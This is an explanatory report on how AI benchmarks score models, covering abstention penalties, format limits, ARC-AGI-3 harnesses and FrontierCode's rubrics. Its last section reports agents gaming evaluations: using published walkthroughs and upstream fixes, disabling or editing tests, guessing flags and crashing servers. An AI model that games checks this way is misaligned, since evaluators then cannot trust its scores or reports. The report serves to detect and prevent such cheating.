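A short-answer test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. Developers select models by their scores, and on such a test a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

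One example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Suppose one model gets 24 of 100 questions right and 76 wrong, while another gets 22 right, gets 26 wrong and abstains on 52. The first is two percentage points more accurate, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, the first scores −52 and the second −4.

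A general version of this rule lets the evaluator choose how sure a model should be before it answers. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the chosen threshold. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects to earn

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, an error costs 3 points, and answering pays only above 75% confidence. (An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), misprints this penalty as 2.)

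| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Other scoring rules create the same incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$ for a correct answer and $-t$ for an error, so at a threshold of 0.85 the model gains 0.15 or loses 0.85. This is the rule above multiplied by $1-t$. An evaluator can also give $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for an error.

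Examiners have long deducted points for errors. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the rule, an approach they call an open rubric, and that existing benchmarks should adopt it. Without a stated rule, it is unclear whether the evaluator wants a best guess or only high-confidence answers. Special tests for false statements already exist, but they have little effect if the best-known benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists ten such benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at best.

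Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on incentives using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a precaution against errors, each model answered SimpleQA questions twice, compared its two answers to each, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have left it out. With the rule stated in the prompt, the precaution improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the models had to choose the better of their two answers and never abstained, so that gain came from having a second try. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had declined every question.

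A model may also misapply the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at a stated threshold of 10%. Abstaining at that threshold improves the expected score only if the chance of being right is below 10%, so unless the items were extremely hard, the model abstained too often. In other experiments, offering "I don't know" as an option or telling the model to abstain changed its behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. Models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. A penalised score therefore depends on a model's knowledge, how well it judges that knowledge and how well it follows the rule.

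Several current benchmarks score abstention, including AA-Omniscience and FACTS (*The Missing "I Don't Know"*, 2026). AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, deducts a point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. That doesn't mean half of Astra's answers were false. The rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

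With a penalty, a model can also top a leaderboard by refusing to answer, if every other model scores below zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends reporting the abstention rate next to the score, along with a measure of the model's stated confidence, such as the Brier score.

*VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in a picture, gives 0.25 points for abstaining, zero for a wrong answer, and the model's stated confidence for a correct one. Since a wrong answer earns zero at any stated confidence, a model scores best by always claiming 100%. The answer is either true or false, so a random guess made with full confidence earns 0.5 on average, twice the reward for abstaining. A model that maximised its score would never abstain and never report an honest confidence, although the scoring rule is meant to encourage both.

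### Whether strict formats hurt reasoning

Graders often need an answer in a form that a program can read. A schema specifies this form, including the field names and the type of each value. The evaluator can ask for this form and reject answers that do not match it, or use software to block any token that would break the schema as the model writes. Blocking guarantees that the grader can read the output, but it may prevent the model from writing what it otherwise would have.

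In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that restricting the format of answers substantially lowered models' performance on reasoning tasks. They gave models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B the same problems with different degrees of restriction, from plain language to enforced JSON, a common format for labelled fields. Stricter formats generally lowered reasoning performance more, but they helped on some classification tasks, where the model only had to pick a label.

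Part of the loss had a simple cause. In one of the tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning, as in this example:

```json
{"answer": "1/2", "reasoning": "Two of the four outcomes have one head."}
```

A language model writes from left to right, so if the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model must answer before it has written any reasoning. Putting the reasoning field first lets the model use that reasoning to reach its answer.

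Will Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) for .txt, a company that develops software for enforcing formats. He objected that the prompts in the two conditions differed in more than format. He reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with prompts he considered equivalent. Accuracy was 78% with enforced structure and 77% without it on school mathematics, 77% and 73% on joining the last letters of words, and 44% and 41% on tracking shuffled objects. The company benefits from this result. The gains of one to four points are too small to show that structure helps, but they are hard to reconcile with a large loss from structure itself.

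The two studies are compatible if most of the harm comes from badly designed formats, such as those that leave no room for reasoning. The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and restrict only the final answer, either in a last field or in a second step that converts the free text. Tam and colleagues recommended this second step. The conversion can introduce errors, so the evaluator should compare a sample of the converted answers with the originals.

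Many current models already have much of this remedy built in, because they reason privately before they write anything the grader sees. Results from 2024 are therefore weak evidence about them. An evaluator can check whether the format changes a model's score by running a sample of questions with and without it, and should report unreadable outputs separately either way. If a model scores 70% and the grader could not read 10% of its outputs, it got 78% of the readable ones right. A user who can repair the format will care about the second figure.

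### Instructions that a program can verify

Some evaluations test whether a model follows instructions about form. Zhou and colleagues at Google built one, IFEval, in 2023. Its roughly 500 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a program can check. A prompt might ask for more than 400 words, or for a certain keyword at least three times. The program counts words or searches the text, so the grade doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing.

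Models often open with a line such as "Sure, here it is", which can break an instruction about how the text should begin. IFEval therefore has a strict score for the output as written and a loose score that also accepts the output if it passes without its first line, its last line or its formatting marks. The loose score removes some false rejects but can add false accepts. For example, a 104-word answer to an instruction to stay under 100 words may pass once its last line is deleted.

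The score also depends on how the evaluator combines the checks. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all the instructions in a three-instruction prompt only 73% of the time. Readers need to know whether the score is the share of instructions followed or the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction.

IFEval measures compliance but not quality, since a program that counts words will pass 400 words of nonsense. Developers can also generate any number of practice prompts from its 25 types of instruction. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, a successor with 58 new types, and found that most models had overfitted to the familiar instructions and did much worse on new ones. A high score on IFEval may therefore reflect practice with its particular instructions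 more than a general ability to follow instructions.

### ARC-AGI-3: only moves count

ARC-AGI-3 restricts the output further than any of these tests. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to play a game without being told the rules or the aim. It gets no credit for explaining the game, however well. It has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the harness accepts the name of an available action in free text or JSON with exactly one action.

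The designers also limited guessing by requiring that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, compared with one in four for a multiple-choice question. They exempted the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial.

Ten members of the public tried each game on first sight, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Human performance also sets the scale for the score. For each level, let $h$ be the median number of actions among the people who completed it and $a$ the number the model took. The official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, calculates

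$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% of the credit and one that takes 50 gets 4%. The cap keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the average. (The paper prints the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%.)

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A model that matches the human figure on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and then gets stuck scores

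$$\frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(0.25)}{15} = 25\%.$$

The evaluator stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because a model that slow could earn at most 4% of the credit for the level. But the levels come in sequence, so a model stopped at the second level cannot attempt the remaining three, which carry 12/15 of the score. A model that learns slowly and then plays well could lose much more than that 4%.

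The budget covers only actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning between moves does not count against the budget, however long it takes. This suits a benchmark meant to measure how much experience a player needs in an unfamiliar game, but it means a high score can require a great deal of computing time.

### One model, two harnesses

At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest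 part of the conversation once it passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. This estimate is consistent with the claim that people can solve every game, because that claim requires only two out of ten players to solve each one.

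In September ARC Prize ran both kinds of harness itself on its semi-private set, 55 games that it withholds from the public. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own way of managing memory, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

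| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, were the best in each column. They come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small differences within a column mean little, and chance could explain why the no-reasoning setting beat low effort on the Standard harness.

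Effort made a difference of 45 points on the Standard harness and about 3 on the other. This fits OpenAI's earlier explanation. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work the game out again, and more effort helps it do so. When it keeps its reasoning, it has little to work out again. The table doesn't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction, because ARC Prize switched both on together.

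Some reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had done this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

Both harnesses restrict the model, but only some of the restrictions also applied to human players. The limit on actions did, under the same count. It is part of what ARC-AGI-3 measures, because a player who could try unlimited moves without penalty would not need to learn the game efficiently. The loss of private reasoning applied only to models. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Standard harness also tests how well a model writes notes for itself. The Provider Adapter result seems fairer on this point for comparing models with people. There, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions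 than the human median on 96% of levels.

The Standard harness is still useful because it gives every developer's model the same interface, and the evaluator can see its notes but not the retained reasoning. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as people do, should succeed under those conditions. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

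Letting developers supply any harness they like would create a different problem, because scores could then reflect strategies written by people. This happened in early tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, when researchers built harnesses around a few public games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products, so this objection applies much less to them.

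ARC Prize now labels the two conditions and reports them separately. Its policy also sets a limit of $10,000 per run, which all twelve Astra runs exceeded. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for evaluators to disclose the harness, the tools and resources available, and the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. Disclosure would have prevented the mistaken comparison with Sol. But an evaluator has to run the same model with and without a restriction, changing nothing else, to find out whether the restriction is distorting the score.

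## Limits on what a submission may change, combined with tests

A harness can restrict a game-playing model to seven kinds of action, but a coding agent needs to be free to edit files. Hidden tests check only how the edited code behaves when it runs. A project's maintainers would send back a patch that duplicates existing code, rewrites files unrelated to the bug, or ignores the project's conventions, even if it passes every hidden test. An evaluator can try to catch such patches by adding limits on the patch itself.

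### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR paid four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they would with an ordinary contribution, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

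Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

Acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. Together, these gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches.

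The size of the gap depends heavily on the 68% figure, and METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in it. With 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the project's standards can't be separated from that person's taste. METR found weaker evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores. That difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

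METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found one task on which valid work had failed the tests. Aggarwal and Hu's upper bound for false rejects was much higher, but METR's sample was small and not random, and a maintainer applies a stricter standard than a loosened test.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and better tests could catch those. Others worked but were badly written, which no test of behaviour can detect. Claude Opus 4 got barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet far more of its failures were due to code quality alone. METR does not conclude that models can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have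 prevented many of the complaints.

### What FrontierCode checks

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, presented a benchmark meant to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a patch. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built the 150 tasks from projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short description of the task along with the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The grader then applies a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the maintainer wrote for that task. The criteria use several kinds of check:

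| What the check is for | How it works | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| The change works | Hidden tests run on the patched code | A program |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code meets build and format rules | The project's own commands run and must report success | A program |
| The agent's own tests detect the problem | They run on the unrepaired code and must fail | A program |
| The change stays within set files and a set size | A script compares the patch with the limits | A program |
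| The change stays in the right part of a file | A model reads the patch | A model |
| The change works, where many designs are valid | A model adapts the tests or the code, then the tests run | A model and a program |
| The code is well written | A model scores the patch against the maintainer's instructions | A model |

The first three rows are objective tests. The fourth is a structural limit, which can restrict which files the agent may touch, or cap the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code or the number of files. In the last three rows, the score depends on a language model. The maintainer writes the instruction for judging code quality, but a model applies it. Lu and colleagues don't name that model or give the share of criteria it decides, so a reader can't tell how much of a Claude model's score, for example, might come from another Claude model's judgment.

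The adapted tests are meant to solve the pyreverse problem, in which the hidden tests import a helper function by a name the agent couldn't have known. Cognition's tool has a model change such details to match the submission, then runs the tests as usual. The model might also remove a real requirement, as with Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, or even repair a fault in the submission. An evaluator can guard against this by running the adapted tests on the unrepaired code and on some patches known to be wrong, all of which should still fail.

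One task shows what the rubric adds to the tests. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning a program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error stream. This prints the same output, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The patch fails the maintainer's rubric for this reason.

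The maintainer's objection is reasonable. In an ordinary review, though, the contributor would get a comment and probably fix the problem in a few minutes, whereas FrontierCode gives the attempt a score of zero.

### Testing the agent's own tests

Maintainers usually want a new test with every bug fix, so that the bug can't return unnoticed. An agent can comply by adding a test that checks nothing useful. FrontierCode therefore runs the agent's tests on the code from before the fix, where a test that detects the bug has to fail.

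Consider the median function from the start of this report, which returned 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. Here are three tests an agent might submit with its repair:

| The test expects | On the old code | On the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| The median of 3, 1, 2 is 2 | passes | passes |
| The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5 | fails | passes |
| The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2 | fails | fails |

Running the tests on the old code shows that the first is useless, because it passes there. It doesn't expose the third, which is wrong but fails on the old code just as a valid test would. An evaluator should therefore run each test on both the old and the repaired code, and accept only tests that fail before the repair and pass after it.

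Even then, a weak test can be accepted if the task adds a new function. Any test that calls `LOG_WARNING` fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, whatever else the test checks. For such tasks, the evaluator can run the agent's tests on deliberately broken versions of the reference solution, as in Yu and colleagues' mutation testing.

### Gates and weighted sums

Each criterion in FrontierCode is either a blocker, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, such as readability. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. With $c_i = 1$ for a criterion that the submission meets and 0 for one it doesn't, weights $w_i$, and $B$ for the set of blockers, the score is

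$$S = \left(\prod_{j \in B} c_j\right) \times \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The product is 1 if the submission clears every blocker and 0 if it fails any, so each blocker acts as a gate. A plain weighted sum includes only the fraction, not the product.

For example, an agent might repair the median function but sort the caller's list in place. Another part of the program needs the original order, so an existing test then fails.

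| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests for even-length lists pass | yes | 40 | yes |
| Existing tests still pass | yes | 20 | no |
| At most 40 changed lines, in the function's file and its tests | yes | 15 | yes |
| The agent's tests fail on the old code | yes | 10 | yes |
| The patch uses the project's existing helpers | no | 10 | yes |
| Names are clear | no | 5 | yes |

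The weighted sum gives this patch 80 out of 100, while the gated score gives it zero. A patch that met all the blockers but neither of the other two criteria would get 85 under both methods. The weighted sum therefore rates the two patches almost equally, although a maintainer would merge only the second. An empty patch would get at least 35 points under the weighted sum, because it breaks no existing tests and stays within the size limit.

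Gates discard information, however. The patch above is one line away from acceptable, but it scores the same as an empty patch. This loss matters most on hard tasks, where nearly every attempt scores zero. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the hardest 50. A developer who wants to see gradual progress on those 50 would learn more from the share of blockers each attempt cleared.

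Non-blocking criteria have little influence on the results. Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 cleared every blocker in 57.6% of its attempts on the full set and scored 53.8%. If both figures come from the same runs, patches that cleared every blocker earned about 93% of the available weight on average, and the non-blocking criteria together lowered the model's score by less than four points. Whether a maintainer classes a criterion as a blocker therefore affects the score far more than the criterion's weight does.

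### What each extra gate costs

Every gate sometimes rejects good work. If each of $n$ gates wrongly rejects a share $r$ of good submissions, and the errors are independent, the share of good submissions that fail at least one gate is

$$1 - (1-r)^n.$$

Six gates that each wrongly reject 3% of good work together reject $1 - 0.97^6$, or about 17% of it. Twenty such gates would reject about 46%. In a weighted sum with six equal criteria, the same errors would lower the score of good work by only 3% on average.

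Independent mistakes are close to the worst case. If all six gates made their mistakes on the same submissions, they would wrongly reject only 3% in total. The actual total is probably between these two cases, because an unusual but valid design may both exceed the size limit and score poorly with the model that judges quality.

Adding gates doesn't reduce false accepts proportionally. A wrong patch may have just one flaw, and only a gate that checks for that flaw can stop it. Five checks on style, size and formatting won't catch a median function that gives wrong results for even-length lists. It makes sense to add a gate for a flaw the others miss, and to try it on good submissions first to see whether it wrongly rejects any.

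FrontierCode does something like this. Each task's writer plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with bad work, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. The writer also produces four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. But a gate that wrongly rejects 3% of good work will usually accept a single alternative solution. An evaluator would need about 100 good solutions to have a 95% chance of seeing one such error. Pooling the alternatives from all 150 tasks would give a reasonable estimate of the average error rate, provided the evaluator counted the rejections before fixing the rubrics.

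### The claim of 81% fewer errors

Lu and colleagues advertise an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-bench Pro's, where a false positive is a false accept. Further down, they claim 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", but there they count false rejects as well as false accepts. It would be a coincidence if the same percentage were right for both claims.

Cognition did the measurement itself, and Lu and colleagues describe the method only as "analysis of agent trajectories", meaning the records of agents' attempts. The result could depend on the reviewers' standard. If they counted every unmergeable patch as wrong, a benchmark that checks for mergeability would do better almost by definition. The claim would be more impressive if they had counted as wrong only patches that don't work.

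The false-accept rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose exactly a fifth of the passing patches are wrong on each of two benchmarks. If 60% of attempts pass on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one, false accepts make up 12% of all attempts on the first and 2.4% on the second. The second rate is 80% lower, though the grader is no better. Measuring false accepts as a share of passing patches, or of wrong patches, would avoid this problem.

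A large improvement is still plausible. Rajan tried to write wrong patches that pass the tests, and succeeded far less often on DeepSWE, another benchmark with purpose-written tests, than on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. FrontierCode also tested its own rubrics before release by trying to cheat them, which should have removed the easiest ways to do so.

An outsider would need the tasks, the attempts and the reviewers' label for each one to verify the 81%. Cognition doesn't plan to release the tasks, because models could then be trained on them. It has invited other developers to have their models evaluated, but a score alone won't show whether the rubric was right. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info".

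Cognition also has a commercial interest. According to Cognition's *Research*, the company trains its own models for software engineering. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how the team of Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's authors, trains and tests the models behind Devin. A benchmark that favours the qualities Devin's developers work on would help sales, even if nobody intended it. But Alberti says that models with excellent benchmark scores have repeatedly disappointed his engineers, so the company also has a practical reason to want an accurate test.

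Cognition could settle much of this without publishing any tasks. It could ask outside maintainers to review a random sample of passing and failing patches without seeing the scores, as METR did. It could also run the patches the projects actually merged through its blockers. In 60% of the original tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the merged one, partly because its reviewers found overlooked edge cases. If many merged patches fail the blockers, FrontierCode sets a higher standard than mergeability.

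### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

When Cognition published Sonnet 5's score on 30 June, it warned that "coming adjustments" to FrontierCode might change the rankings slightly. The main change that Epoch AI describes in version 1.1 is that a run scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting an internet source that contains the solution. Agents may still use the internet legitimately.

The likely reason is solution contamination, a risk that the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also describes for agents with an unrestricted command line. Switching off the internet would be simpler, but working developers look things up all the time. If some sources are allowed, a person or a program must decide which ones were unfair, and this extra check will also reject some valid submissions.

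Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed on 27 October. It draws on 55% more repositories, its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. If the average number of blockers rose from six to between eight and nine, and each wrongly rejected 3% of good work, the total share of good work rejected would grow from 17% to about 23%. Cognition says it also audited the criteria more rigorously, which may have lowered each one's error rate.

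All eight models in Cognition's comparison scored lower on version 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 11 points to 28, so version 2.0 separates the models better. Cognition changed the projects, the size of the tasks and the number of blockers together, so we can't tell from the scores which change mattered most. The models may also have run in different harnesses. Version 1.1 used several, including Devin, and a difference of two or three points could come from the harness.

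Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth of the eight models, and its score dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%. A company that only wanted to flatter its product would be unlikely to publish that result. The drop could also mean that SWE-2 was unusually well suited to the older tasks, which might happen if the same company built both.

### When a good repair needs more room

The obvious objection to scope limits is that some bugs deserve a wider repair than the issue asks for. Suppose the statistics library with the faulty median has the same mistake in another file, in its function for quartiles, the values that divide a sorted list into four parts. The issue mentions only the median. A conscientious developer might fix both functions, but under the limit in the example above, that patch would score zero, while one that fixed only the median would pass.

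One argument for the limits is that a maintainer has to read every changed line, and any of them can introduce a bug. Many maintainers would prefer one small patch for the median and a separate report about the quartiles. FrontierCode's limits also come from people who know the project, and the check with an alternative solution gives them a chance to notice that a limit is too tight.

Cognition has accepted part of the objection in version 2.0. Its new "thoroughness" criteria cover requirements that an agent should infer from the task and the existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent has to fix both, so the agent that repaired only the median would now fail.

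That leaves the agent to guess which kind of maintainer it is working for, with one attempt and no way to ask. If nothing in the task or the project's guidelines favours one scope over the other, the criterion has the same fault as the underspecified prompts in SWE-bench Pro, however reasonable the maintainer's preference is. An evaluator can check for this fault by giving the task to several experienced engineers who haven't seen the rubric. The evaluator can fairly require fixing both functions if nearly all of the engineers do so, but if they split, neither choice should be a blocker.

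Limits on particular files are easier to defend than limits on length, because a maintainer can give a reason for each file. A line limit penalizes sixty lines of useful tests as much as sixty lines of needless rewriting. If an evaluator wants to discourage long patches, they could use a non-blocking criterion, so that a sound but long repair would lose a few points instead of its whole score.

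## Keeping the model away from the answers and the grader

A limit on which files a patch may change is useful only if the agent can't edit the script that enforces it. Answer keys and hidden tests are also unreliable if the agent can edit them, or even just read them. In the median example, an agent with write access could change the expected values to match its output, and one with only read access could return 2.5 without computing the median.

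The evaluator therefore has to know what the agent can read, what it can write to and what the grader relies on. The agent may be able to read leftover files, web pages and error messages as well as the answer key. Write access is most dangerous when it covers something the grader relies on. If the grader takes its verdict from a results file that the agent can write to, the verdict amounts to the agent's own report of its success or failure.

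The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, published a review of its own test records in late 2025. According to CAISI's *Background* to the review, a measurement goes wrong when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. An agent that looks up an answer has not earned its pass, even if it broke no stated rule.

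### Answers in memory and answers within reach

Training contamination and solution contamination need different defences. Suppose a project fixed a bug in June 2026 and a model's training data ends that January. The fix can't be in the training data, but an agent with internet access can download it. New questions therefore prevent training contamination but do little about solution contamination. Cutting off internet access stops downloads but doesn't remove answers the model learned in training.

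Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case of apparent memorisation in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes problems in environments for training agents, reports a subtler case in which a model betting on cricket won 61.8% of its bets, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. This is consistent with the model remembering results from its training data, which no network rule could prevent.

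### What CAISI found in its own tests

CAISI used a language model to search its transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Competitors have to break into a system or analyse a file to find a secret string called the flag, so the grader only has to compare two strings. But competitors often publish walkthroughs after a contest. GPT-5 used walkthroughs to solve Cybench tasks three times, and o3 did so once. CAISI had also seen agents find a flag that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

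On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI gave agents internet access so they could install software. On two of 498 tasks, o3 obtained a later version of the project and read how the developers had fixed the bug. CAISI also found models gaming the grader. The model o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have worked as a real repair, in one case by disabling the failing check. On CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server, but several models produced the required effect by other means, such as overloading the server until it stopped responding.

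Successful cheating was rare, but failed attempts were much more common. Every model in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none guessed correctly. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scoring system restores the test files before running them.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* sets out the network rules that followed. Coding evaluations now run fully offline. In cyber evaluations, agents can install packages and visit approved sites, because the transcripts also showed legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

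CAISI also rewrote its instructions. The old CVE-Bench prompt restricted agents to the information and files they were given, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the server's source code, as human researchers do. The new prompt allows this but forbids using published analyses of the vulnerability, and it warns that causing the exploit's effect without using the vulnerability counts as a failure. An overly broad rule penalises the models that follow it, because they give up a legitimate method that less obedient models keep using.

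The review also found that other evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified offline, a difference no leaderboard would have shown. CAISI learned this from those evaluators' transcripts. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred setting.

### How much instructions help

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, an AI security company, tested how far instructions alone can reduce cheating. Twenty-two models from seven developers attempted 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under three prompts, always with a web search tool. The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to search for the flag or a solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

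This produced 1,518 transcripts. A Claude model and a pattern-matching program checked each one, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The researchers then excluded 23 transcripts because Grok 4.20 had ended most of those attempts without doing anything.

| Prompt | Tasks passed | Tasks passed without cheating | Tasks with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
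| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Earlier audits had found far less cheating on Cybench. Kouremetis and colleagues report that CAISI found it in 0.3% of logs and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. In their own analysis, they counted failed attempts too, and treated a search as cheating if the query named the competition or challenge, even if it found nothing. Their baseline also lacked the rule against searching that some other evaluations have.

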